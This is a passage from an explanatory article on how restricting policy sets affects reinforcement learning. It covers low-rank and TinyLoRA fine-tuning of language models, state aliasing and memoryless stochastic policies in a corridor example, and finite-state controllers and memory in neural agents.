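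A larger set of policies can even do worse. *Value Flows* (2025), which trains agents on recorded data, replaced its flow policy with a Gaussian one on four robot-hand tasks with expert data, and average performance rose by 10% over eight random seeds. The paper conjectures that the data cover so narrow a range of behaviour that a flow policy has trouble learning from them and produces actions outside that range. Flow policies can approximate any Gaussian policy, so if this conjecture is right, the Gaussian set helps by making a good policy easier to find.

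### Low-rank changes to a language model

In reinforcement learning for language models, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The studies below mostly use mathematics problems and reward the model for a correct final answer. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's billions of weights.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns only a correction:

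W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where r is the rank. B and A have r(d + k) parameters in total. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 correction to it has only 8,192 parameters. Implementations also multiply BA by a constant. Training begins with B = 0, so the initial policy is the original model's. The restriction couples states because the same correction affects the model's behaviour on every text.

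*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) compared LoRA at different ranks with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate separately for each. In reinforcement learning with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, rank-1 LoRA trained about 3 million parameters and reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning. The policies that rank 1 can represent therefore include some as good as those that full fine-tuning finds on these tasks. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on more difficult problems gave nearly identical learning curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA also worked over a wider range of learning rates, so good policies may be easier to find in the restricted set.

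Thinking Machines had expected this from a rough count of information. The reward only marks a completed answer right or wrong, so it gives about one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits, far less than 3 million parameters can store. But having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that they can represent the right policy. In the corridor, two parameters based on position were nearly useless, while one parameter on the swap-detecting feature was enough.

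The choice of matrices to correct matters in language models too. Each layer has attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and larger matrices that process each position separately. Thinking Machines found that correcting only the attention matrices gave worse results than correcting the larger ones, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised training, this held even when the two sets of corrections had about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion for the attention matrices and 0.24 billion for the others). LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning on supervised datasets too large for its capacity.

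The *Tina* reasoning models, which have 1.5 billion parameters, were also trained by reinforcement learning with low-rank updates (LoRA). They matched or sometimes beat other models trained from the same starting point. This is further evidence that the restricted set contains policies at least as good as those the other training runs found.

### Thirteen parameters

Even rank 1 leaves millions of parameters because every matrix needs its own A and B. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a smaller version called TinyLoRA:

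W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W and describe its strongest directions. TinyLoRA usually keeps two of these. The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and fixed, so training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. Supervised training reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. Morris and colleagues argue that in supervised learning the model has to absorb every detail of the example solutions, whereas a reward separates what matters from what doesn't.

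They also tested TinyLoRA on six sets of mathematics problems, most of them harder. The table gives average scores for two models. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from earlier work by another group.

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
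| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training 196 parameters gives the first model 87% of the improvement from full training, but gives the second only 29%. Even with 100,352 parameters, the second model falls 4.5 points short of full training. The small policy sets thus contain much better policies than the starting one, but how much of the full improvement they give depends on the model.

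So few parameters suffice partly because the models already have most of the ability they need. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is present before training and only the style has to change, for instance towards longer answers. Their two baselines for GSM8K support this. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76% in one set-up and 88.2% in the other, so 13 parameters add 15 points in the first and less than 4 in the second.

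*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer sign of this. The study trained ten models with a slightly different version of TinyLoRA. Its standard learning method was GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It measured accuracy with random sampling and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

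Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.5% of one set of MATH problems with random sampling and 64.0% with greedy decoding. After GRPO trained four parameters on MATH, the model's accuracy rose by 7.5 points with random sampling but did not improve with greedy decoding. This suggests that the four parameters mainly made the model's choices less random. The policy that GRPO trains did improve, but a small change is enough to produce that improvement.

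Kulkarni and colleagues also searched the same restricted sets with Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores of earlier parameter settings to choose the next one and needs no gradients. Comparing two search methods on one set helps distinguish policies the set lacks from policies that are hard to find. With two parameters and a harder selection of training problems, GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B's sampled accuracy on MATH by 2.2 points and Bayesian optimization improved it by 7.1, so the set contained a better policy than the one GRPO found.

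For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by contrast, GRPO with up to four parameters changed scores by at most 1.9 points, and Bayesian optimization did about as well. The models had room to improve, since LoRA of rank 32 raised their greedy accuracy on GSM8K by about 19 points. In the runs with few parameters, GRPO had little to learn from because at least 90% of its groups of answers early in training had identical rewards and so gave no gradient. Bayesian optimization doesn't have this problem, so its failure is more informative. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that these small sets of parameters apparently lack a useful direction. But they searched only parameter values about as far from zero as GRPO could reach, so a better policy could lie farther out.

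Morris and colleagues found that Llama models barely improve with fewer than five trainable parameters and generally need about ten times as many as Qwen models. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. Larger models needed fewer trainable parameters. They suggest that a handful may be enough to train models with trillions of parameters for many tasks, but the models in their table have only 7 billion.

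### When a higher rank does worse

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems at eight different ranks with otherwise identical settings. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Every rank-1 correction is also available at rank 128, since the additional columns of B can be zero. The rank-128 set therefore contains the policy that scored 79.3%, but training at that rank did not produce a policy with comparable accuracy.

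The collapse depends on the training settings. Thinking Machines used the same base model and saw no collapse at rank 128, but they tuned the learning rate for each rank. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that such tuning could move the point of collapse. In their experiments, which kept the number of passes through the data fixed, larger batches made the collapse worse. At rank 64, doubling the batch size reduced accuracy from 73.1% to 8.7%, and a second random seed gave almost the same result.

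They also tested logic and other puzzles, whereas most of this work tests mathematics. LoRA of rank 8 solved 11.8%, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning. QuanTA, a method that builds higher-rank corrections from a small number of parameters, solved 20.6% while training about 0.5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Each method had only one training run, so the exact order may not hold. Still, the policies QuanTA can represent with relatively few parameters included one at least as good as the policy from full fine-tuning. This experiment doesn't show whether the rank-8 set lacks such a policy or training failed to find it.

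## State aliasing without memory

A memoryless agent's sensors can restrict its policies even if the agent can choose any action probabilities for each observation.

### The effective policy

Let π(a | o) be the probability that the agent takes action a after observation o. Since state s produces observation o with probability β(o | s), the agent's behaviour in the true states, its effective policy, is

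τ(a | s) = Σₒ β(o | s) π(a | o)

In words, the action probabilities in a state are the average of the agent's responses to the observations that the state can produce, weighted by how often it produces them. If the sensor has no noise, each state produces only one observation. All states with the same observation then have equal action probabilities:

τ(a | s) = τ(a | s′) for every action a

The same equation holds for a noisy sensor if each observation is as likely in s as in s′. Because of aliasing, changing the agent's response to one observation changes its behaviour in every state that can produce that observation.

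Müller and Montúfar call the set of all effective policies the effective policy polytope. A polytope is a convex shape with flat sides, such as a cube. The policies over observations form a polytope, and the averaging formula is linear, so it maps this polytope to another one. The average of two effective policies is therefore also an effective policy. The same is often false for softmax policies. But the effective policy polytope is almost never a product of one set per state, so it is seldom statewise convex.

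In a later paper, *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022), Müller and Montúfar count (|S| − |O|)(|A| − 1) equality constraints for a noiseless sensor. These reduce the policy set from |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions to |O|(|A| − 1), the same number as if the observations were the states. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) describes planning software that builds in this restriction by using one adjustable probability for each pair of observation and action.

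### Two observations in the corridor

In the three-state corridor, a sensor that confuses two states gives the agent only two distinct observations, so its possible policies form a two-dimensional slice of the cube of all policies. If states 1 and 2 look alike, for instance, then p₁ = p₂, and the slice is a rectangle that cuts diagonally through the cube and includes four of its eight corners. Montúfar and colleagues illustrate the general case with a set of this shape.

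The cost depends on which states look alike:

| States that look alike | Best probabilities of right in states 1, 2, 3 | Expected steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.41, 0.41, 1 | 6.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 9 |
| All three | 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 | 11.7 |

Confusing states 1 and 3 does not slow the agent down, because going right is best in both. Confusing state 2 with either of the others makes the agent much slower, although the policy set has two dimensions in all three cases. With states 1 and 2 aliased, the agent should always go right in state 3. If it goes right with probability p in the other two states, it needs 1 + 1/p + 2/(1 − p) steps on average to reach the goal from state 1. This average is lowest at p = √2 − 1. In the last three rows of the table, no deterministic memoryless policy reaches the goal from state 1.

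### A noisy sensor

Suppose instead that a sensor detects whether the actions are swapped but gives the wrong reading with probability e. Let x be the agent's probability of going right when the reading is "normal" and y its probability when the reading is "swapped". The effective policy is

p₁ = p₃ = (1 − e)x + ey

p₂ = ex + (1 − e)y

The agent can choose any x and y between 0 and 1. With e = 0.1, the pairs (p₁, p₂) form a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.9). Since y cannot be negative, p₂ is at least a ninth of p₁, so the agent cannot always go right in state 1 while always going left in state 2.

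The best policy is to trust the sensor, with x = 1 and y = 0. The agent's response to each reading is deterministic, but its effective policy is stochastic because the sensor is sometimes wrong. The agent needs about 3.6 steps on average, compared with 3 if the sensor is perfect.

As the sensor's error rate e rises, the parallelogram narrows, and at e = 0.5 it collapses to the line p₁ = p₂ = p₃. The agent's best policy is to trust the sensor completely until e reaches about 0.43. Above that, the agent does better if it sometimes goes right even when the reading is "swapped".

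### Two states and one observation

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, used a problem with two states to show how much aliasing can reduce an agent's reward. The states, a and b, look the same to the agent. From either state, action A leads to a and action B leads to b. Changing state earns a reward of R, and staying earns −R.

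An agent that observes the state can switch states on every step and get R each time, for a discounted return of R/(1 − γ). A deterministic memoryless agent must always choose the same action. At best, this action switches states on the first step, after which the agent stays there and gets −R on every later step. Its best return is R − γR/(1 − γ).

An agent that picks A and B with equal probability gets an expected reward of zero on every step. If it could alternate strictly between A and B, it would get R on every step except possibly the first, but that requires memory of the last action or of the number of steps so far. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are:

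| Policy | Return |
| --- | --- |
| Best policy with full observation | 10 |
| Strict alternation, which needs memory | 8 at worst |
| A or B with equal probability | 0 |
| Always the same action | −8 at best |

A short calculation covers all the memoryless policies. Let p be the probability of choosing B. From the second step onward, the agent is in state b with probability p, because B leads there from either state. In state a its expected reward is (2p − 1)R, and in state b it is (1 − 2p)R. The average of the two, weighted by how often the agent is in each state, is

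−(2p − 1)²R

This is zero at p = ½ and −R at p = 0 and p = 1. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, the first reward averages zero for every p, so p = ½ is exactly optimal. If it always starts in state a, choosing B slightly more than half the time can raise the return to 1/36, or about 0.03, when R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, since R can be any size. However, a larger R also increases every other difference in the problem. The average reward per step gives a comparison that doesn't depend on the size of R. For R = 1, Williams and Singh report averages of −1 for both deterministic policies and 0 for the best stochastic one (*Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, 1998). No reward is lower than −1, so in the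 long run the best deterministic memoryless policy does as badly as any policy can.

### The fully aliased corridor

In Sutton and Barto's original corridor, all three states look alike. The agent's only choice is p, its probability of going right, so its policies form the diagonal of the cube from "always left" to "always right". Setting p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = p in the formula for the corridor's value gives

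V(p) = −(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p))

The expected number of steps is −V, which we can split into two parts:

−V(p) = 4/p + 2/(1 − p)

The first term grows without limit as p approaches 0, because the agent gets stuck in state 1. The second grows without limit as p approaches 1, because the agent keeps moving between states 1 and 2. The derivative is zero when 4/p² = 2/(1 − p)², so the best odds of going right are √2 to 1. This gives p = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59 and a value of −(6 + 4√2) ≈ −11.7.

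The best p is above one half because two of the three states require going right. Its exact value matters little, since an agent with any p between 0.4 and 0.7 takes fewer than 13.4 steps on average. Policies with p near 0 or 1 do far worse. A value-learning agent that takes 10% random actions can have only p = 0.95 or p = 0.05, which give values of about −44 and −82.

### Why randomizing helps

To reach the goal, the agent must go left in state 2 and then right in state 3. If both states give the same observation, a memoryless agent has the same probability p of going left in each, so it takes the two required actions with probability p(1 − p). This is zero for both deterministic policies (p = 0 and p = 1). A memoryless agent can take different actions in states with the same observation only if it randomizes.

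Randomizing doesn't reduce the total rate of mistakes, because the agent goes the wrong way with probability 1 − p in state 1 and p in state 2, which always add up to 1. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a general version for agents that treat two histories alike. If the better of two bets clearly differs between the histories, the agent must make errors after at least one of them.

But an agent that randomizes eventually gets out instead of repeating its mistakes forever. The corridor's transitions are deterministic, so an agent with a deterministic memoryless policy repeats the same loop endlessly if it returns to a state.

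An agent that sees the state can avoid such loops by choosing a suitable action in each state, so it never needs to randomize. If we fix the agent's behaviour in all states but one, the corridor's value is a ratio of two linear functions of the probability of going right in that state. Where the denominator is not zero, this ratio has no peak strictly between 0 and 1, so one of the two deterministic choices is at least as good as any mixture.

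When several states share a probability, the ratio can contain higher powers of it. Müller and Montúfar (2021) proved that the ratio's degree is at most the number of states that can produce the observation. In the fully aliased corridor, the denominator p(1 − p) has degree two, and the value peaks between p = 0 and p = 1. This is possible because changing the shared probability also changes how often the agent visits each state.

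Aliasing can lead the agent to take an action that it would never take if it saw the state, rather than make randomizing worthwhile. In an example by Montúfar and colleagues, two states look alike, and each of two actions brings a large reward in one state and a large penalty in the other. A third action brings a moderate penalty in both but leads to a state with a large reward. An agent that sees the state takes the rewarding action, but an agent that doesn't may do better with the third action, which avoids the risk of the large penalty.

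### How much randomization is enough

A memoryless agent never needs to randomize after an observation that identifies the state. Montúfar and colleagues also bounded the total randomization an optimal memoryless policy needs. A deterministic policy uses one action per observation. If |U| observations can come from more than one state, some optimal policy uses at most |U|(|A| − 1) additional actions in total across all observations.

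*Geometry of Policy Improvement* (Montúfar and Rauh, 2017) gives a sharper bound for each observation. If at most k states can produce the observation, the agent needs to randomize among at most k actions. For example, when two states look alike, two actions are enough even if a hundred are available. These may not be the actions that would be best in each state.

The proof starts with any memoryless policy and defines Q(s, a) as the return from taking action a in state s and then following that policy. For each observation, a new distribution over actions must have an average Q-value at least as high as the old one's in each of the k states that can produce the observation, which gives k linear conditions. The old distribution satisfies them, and a geometric argument shows that some distribution over at most k actions does too. Switching to that distribution cannot lower the value of any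 state. When k is 1, the new distribution is a single action, as in the familiar result for full observation.

Sometimes the agent needs all k actions. Montúfar and colleagues describe a problem with n states that all look alike and n actions, each correct in one state. The correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random state, while a wrong action gives a reward of −1 and leaves it where it is. If the agent takes the correct action in some state with probability q, it spends an average of 1/q steps there per visit. An agent that never uses one of the actions eventually gets stuck in the state that requires it. The best memoryless policy gives all n actions equal probability.

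The bound can make learning easier, because the learner can search a smaller set that still contains an optimal policy. Montúfar and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent senses only its immediate surroundings. Two cells that need different actions look the same, so every deterministic memoryless policy fails to reach the reward. The set of memoryless policies in this maze has 30 dimensions, but some optimal policy uses one action for each observation plus at most six extra actions in total.

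Policy formulas with 2 and 11 dimensions could not represent a good enough policy, while those with 23, 29 and 30 dimensions could represent a nearly optimal one. Across five training runs for each formula, learning went best with 23 dimensions.

### Learning memoryless policies

A learning method can look for the right action probabilities without knowing which states look alike. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1994) presents a method that estimates how well each action does after each observation, then shifts some probability towards the better actions. The paper proves that the method converges to a local maximum of the average reward. The resulting policy may not be the best memoryless policy, which is NP-hard to find in general.

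A simple policy gradient method can learn a near-optimal policy in the fully aliased corridor. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* tests REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of each action it took based on the total reward that followed. With a good step size, the total reward per episode, averaged over 100 runs, approaches the optimum of about −11.7 within 1,000 episodes.

Williams and Singh tested a variant of the method by Jaakkola and colleagues on four problems. In the two-state problem, the variant started with action probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and came close to the optimal even split. Another problem was a grid world in which the agent senses only whether there are walls immediately to its east and west. The agent chooses among four directions in each of nine cells, but those cells produce only four different observations, so aliasing reduces the policy set from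 27 dimensions to 12.

The best deterministic memoryless policy in this grid earns an average reward of 0.024 per step, the learned stochastic policy earned 0.047, and a method with memory earned 0.12. Randomizing therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between the deterministic policy and the method with memory.

In another of their problems, the agent assigns incoming jobs to three servers, each of which is fastest at one type of job. The agent sees the type of the waiting job but not how busy the servers are. The best deterministic policy always picks the fastest server for the job and places 87% of jobs, dropping the rest because the chosen server is full. The learned policy placed 95% by sending about a quarter of the most common type of job to the server that is fastest at the rarest type, which relieved the busiest server. These results come from single training runs, but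 Williams and Singh evaluated the learned policies in the grid world and the server problem over a million steps each.

Randomizing may help less on other tasks. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, note that experiments by Cohen and Parmentier cast doubt on the general advantage of stochastic policies. In those experiments, memoryless policies came within 20% of the best value for any policy, with or without memory, on 60% of the problems. Van Zuijlen and Antunes believe that how much stochastic policies help depends heavily on the structure of the observations. They prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety are essential.

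Aliasing can also distort an agent's value estimates, even when it doesn't harm the best policy. *Learning Without State-Estimation* gives an example with two observations that both lead, with no immediate reward, to the same third observation. A reward of 2 always follows one step later if the agent started from the first observation, but not if it started from the second. One-step temporal-difference learning, TD(0), estimates an observation's value from the next reward and the estimated value of the next observation, so it gives the first two observations the same value.

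*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar case. One door leads to a treasure and another to a tiger, but both rooms are dark, so they look the same. The best policy that uses only the last observation is as good as any policy with memory. But for a policy that always enters, the one-step value equations give the observations "left" and "right" the same value, since both lead to "dark".

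### Identical features

Sutton and Barto's version of the corridor aliases the states through their features rather than through a sensor. The feature vector is (1, 0) for going right and (0, 1) for going left in every state, so the policies form the same diagonal line as those of an agent whose sensor always gives the same reading.

Nearly identical features have a similar effect if the learner cannot yet separate the states. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the agent's return is γp(1 − q), where p and q are its probabilities of choosing the first of two actions in two states. An unrestricted agent picks p = 1 and q = 0 and gets a return of γ.

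Suppose the function approximator can only make the two probabilities differ by a fixed amount ε, so that q = p − ε. The best choice is then p = (1 + ε)/2 and q = (1 − ε)/2, which gives a return of γ(1 + ε)²/4. If the states are fully aliased, ε is zero and the agent gets a quarter of the unrestricted return. A difference of 0.1 raises this to about 30%, and a difference of 0.5 raises it to about 56%.

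## What memory gives back

In the fully aliased corridor, the best memoryless policy takes about 11.7 steps on average, while an agent with one bit of memory needs only three.

### Finite-state controllers

An agent with a finite-state controller has a fixed number n of memory states. At each step, it uses its observation o and its current memory state m to choose both an action a and its next memory state m′, with probability

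π(a, m′ | o, m)

A policy with n = 1 memory state is memoryless. One bit gives two memory states, and L bits give 2ᴸ. Anything the agent carries from one step to the next can serve as memory, including how far it has got through an option. Even a small memory can store a record of an event from the distant past, but it can distinguish at most n different pasts at any one time.

In the corridor, suppose the bit starts at 0 and the agent follows two rules:

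| Bit | Move | New bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | right | 1 |
| 1 | left | 0 |

The agent goes right to state 2, left to state 3 and right to the goal. Its value is −3, the same as for an agent that sees the state. Along this path, the bit is 1 in state 2 and 0 in states 1 and 3, so it gives the agent the same information as a perfect sensor that detects whether the actions are swapped. If the bit starts at 1 by mistake, the agent takes four steps instead of three.

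There are 16 deterministic one-bit controllers for this corridor. If the bit starts at 0, one of them reaches the goal in three steps, another reaches it in four, and the other 14 never reach it. The agent also has to learn to write and read the bit at the same time, because a randomly written bit contains no information about which way to go, and what the agent writes has no effect if it ignores the bit.

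Some papers define controllers more narrowly, so that the action depends only on the memory state and the observation affects only the next memory state. *My Brain is Full* (2013) calls the looser version a free finite-memory policy.

### Memory outside the agent

We can also treat the memory as part of the environment and leave the agent memoryless. Müller and Montúfar credit this idea to Michael Littman (1993) and to Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, who compare it in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999) to writing a grocery list or tying a string around a finger.

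In the enlarged problem, a state is a pair (s, m), an observation is a pair (o, m) and an action is a pair (a, m′). The action (a, m′) changes s as a does in the original problem and sets the memory to m′. A memoryless policy for the enlarged problem gives the probability of each (a, m′) after each (o, m). A finite-state controller for the original problem consists of the same probabilities, so the two behave identically and earn the same reward. Results about memoryless policies therefore apply to policies with finite memory.

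With one bit of memory, the corridor becomes a problem with six states, two observations and four actions. Its memoryless policies form a six-dimensional set, up from one dimension in the original corridor. The agent still cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart when the bit is the same, but it no longer needs to randomize.

Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to write to the memory. The agent can write as part of every move, which multiplies the number of actions by 2ᴸ for L bits. Or it can have separate actions for changing a bit, which adds only a few actions but uses a step for each write. They usually prefer separate actions because these keep the problem smaller.

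If writing to memory is a separate action from moving, a deterministic agent fails in the fully aliased corridor. A move changes neither the observation nor the memory, so the agent repeats the same move forever, however many bits of memory it has.

Memory works better when the agent passes recognizable places. In the load–unload problem, a cart travels back and forth along a row of five locations, with "unload" at the left end and "load" at the right. It recognizes both ends, but the three locations between them look the same, and it cannot see whether it is loaded. One bit of memory is enough. The cart goes right while the bit is set, clears it at the loading end, and then goes left.

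Without memory, the cart's only real choice is its probability p of going right in the three middle locations. If r = (1 − p)/p, the outward trip takes 4 + 6r + 4r² + 2r³ steps on average, and the return trip takes the same with 1/r in place of r. The total is lowest at p = ½, where it averages 32 steps. With one bit of memory that takes a separate action to write, the cart needs nine steps, four moves each way and one write.

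Peshkin and colleagues tested two learning methods on this problem, with 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. SARSA(1) estimates the value of each action from the total reward that follows it, while VAPS(1) adjusts action probabilities directly, much like REINFORCE. Most runs of both methods settled on nine steps, although some later got worse.

They then added a second loading location, where the cart picks up the wrong load and gets a penalty. VAPS consistently found a near-optimal policy, but SARSA did not. Peshkin and colleagues explain that SARSA penalizes every action in a failed trial equally. VAPS changes an action's weight according to how much more often the agent took it than expected under its policy, so the penalty mostly lowers the weight of the one unusual choice that led to the wrong load.

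Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues extended VAPS to general finite-state controllers in *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013; first appeared in 1999) and tested it on balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the agent could observe the positions and speeds of both cart and pole, a memoryless policy was enough, and the agent learned it faster than a controller with two memory states. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger set of policies the controller can represent.

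Memoryless agents failed when they couldn't observe either speed. Controllers with two to ten memory states did better, and performance rose with the number of states. The researchers stopped at 500,000 trials, so they don't know how well the controllers would eventually have done.

### Full histories and belief states

An agent with unlimited memory can base each action on its entire history of observations and actions. With two actions and two observations, there are 4ᵗ possible histories after t steps, or more than a million after ten.

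If the agent knows how the environment works, it can replace the history with a belief state, which gives the probability b(s) that it is in each state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ β(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The symbol ∝ means the agent rescales the results to sum to one. The belief state retains everything in the history that matters for future rewards, so the agent can treat it as the state of a new, fully observed decision process.

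For example, suppose the agent in the fully aliased corridor is equally likely to start in any of the three states, and can tell only whether it has reached the goal. Its beliefs then develop as follows:

| Step | Belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Best move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | right |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | left |
| 3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | right |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | left |
| 5 | 0, 0, 1 | right |

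If the agent started in state 3, it reaches the goal on its first move. Otherwise, it must have started in state 1 or 2, and the move has swapped those two states. It finishes after one, three or five steps, for an average of three, while an agent that sees the state averages two steps. The best moves alternate between right and left, so an agent with one bit of memory does as well here as one with unlimited memory.

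*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) notes that an optimal policy may need infinite memory. Planning is also difficult because beliefs vary continuously. Even with three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle.

Müller and Montúfar cite two results on how hard it is to find the best policy with unlimited memory. For a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable using computer memory that grows polynomially with problem size. Computer scientists expect the running time to grow faster than any polynomial. For an infinite number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

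Undecidability does not rule out good approximations. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (Hansen, 2013; first appeared in 1998) describes an algorithm that can find a finite-state controller whose value is within any chosen margin of the optimum when future rewards are discounted, though the controller may have to be very large.

Another approach is to fix the number of memory states in advance and look for the best controller of that size. For deterministic controllers, deciding whether one of a fixed size meets a given requirement is NP-complete, according to *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025), so an algorithm exists, but the problem is hard in the worst case.

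*Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013; first appeared in 1999) shows why this can be practical. Under a fixed controller, the environment state and memory state together form a Markov chain, so the ordinary Bellman equations give the controller's value without computing belief states. In under six hours, their search found the best controller with four memory states for a maze with almost 1,000 states. The agent sensed only its orientation and the walls around it, and sometimes slipped when it tried to move.

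### Memory in neural networks

Most current agents use a neural network to learn what to remember. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers and updates it after each observation, so it works much like a controller with very many memory states. A transformer keeps a window of past inputs and selects which of them to use at each step.

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such agents can replace old information with new. In their Endless T-Maze, the agent walks through a series of corridors. At the start of each corridor, it sees a cue that indicates whether to turn left or right at the end. Each new cue makes the previous one irrelevant, so a controller with one bit of memory could solve the task by overwriting that bit at every cue.

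The study compared a memoryless network with four kinds of memory:

- LSTM, a recurrent network with "gates" that learn when to keep, replace or use each stored number
- GTrXL, a transformer adapted for reinforcement learning
- Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM), which stores traces of past inputs that fade over time
- Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM), which stores a matrix and learns which parts to strengthen or weaken

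The researchers trained each agent ten times and tested each trained agent on 100 episodes. The table shows how often the agents made every turn correctly.

| Corridor length | Corridors | Memoryless | LSTM | GTrXL | FFM | SHM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 5 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Always 5 | 3 | 24% | 100% | 17% | 100% | 67% |
| Always 5 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 61% | 100% | 23% |
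| Random, 1 to 10 | 1 | 24% | 100% | 57% | 100% | 91% |
| Random, 1 to 10 | 3 | 0% | 98% | 16% | 0% | 6% |
| Random, 1 to 10 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that guesses at every junction succeeds 50% of the time with one corridor and 12.5% of the time with three, so the transformer usually did little better than guessing. It probably failed to learn the task, because its window was longer than the episode and so still contained the cue. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the transformer learns poorly when rewards are rare. It succeeded every time on a simple task with more frequent feedback, where the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time.

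FFM did well when all corridors had the same length but failed when the lengths varied and there were several cues. This is consistent with how its memory traces fade over time. With equal corridors, the latest cue is always the same age when the agent reaches a junction, so the agent can rely on how far each trace has faded. With random lengths, the cue's age varies. An LSTM can instead learn to use its gates to discard the old cue whenever a new one appears. In a further test, a recurrent network without gates did much worse than the LSTM, which supports this explanation.

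All five agents scored zero on both the medium and hard versions of Color-Cubes, another task, which involved keeping track of several moving objects. The agent had to visit three coloured cubes on a five-by-five grid, and the cubes sometimes jumped to new places. It saw their colours only occasionally and had to remember which cube was where. Because every score was zero, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from memory and how much from other parts of the task.

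Transformers did better in a broader comparison, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The tasks included mazes, the game Battleship and robot control from camera images. The researchers chose tasks in which agents did better when they received more information about the state. Over 30 training runs, two recurrent agents and a transformer beat the memoryless agent but did worse than agents that received more information.

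Tao and colleagues also found that a recurrent network can help for reasons unrelated to missing information. On several simulated robots, recurrent agents that were missing some measurements scored higher than memoryless agents that had all of them. A higher score alone therefore doesn't prove that an agent remembers well.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* by building ten simple games in two versions, one that shows the full state and one that hides part of it. They tested seven kinds of memory, including recurrent networks and a transformer. On the fully visible games, where memory is unnecessary, all seven did worse on average than a memoryless network.

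These agents also had trouble ignoring the past. In the fully visible games, only the current image matters, but images from the first two-thirds of an episode still considerably affected the agents' value estimates. Adding noise to a single image could change a recurrent agent's actions long afterwards. Changing the order of the first few images also disrupted the agents, including a transformer.

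A transformer with a fixed window also cannot use anything that happened before the window began. Wang and colleagues note that such a window is enough for their version of Breakout, where the ball sometimes disappears and only recent images matter. No fixed window is long enough for a game in which the agent must count events over a whole episode of any length.

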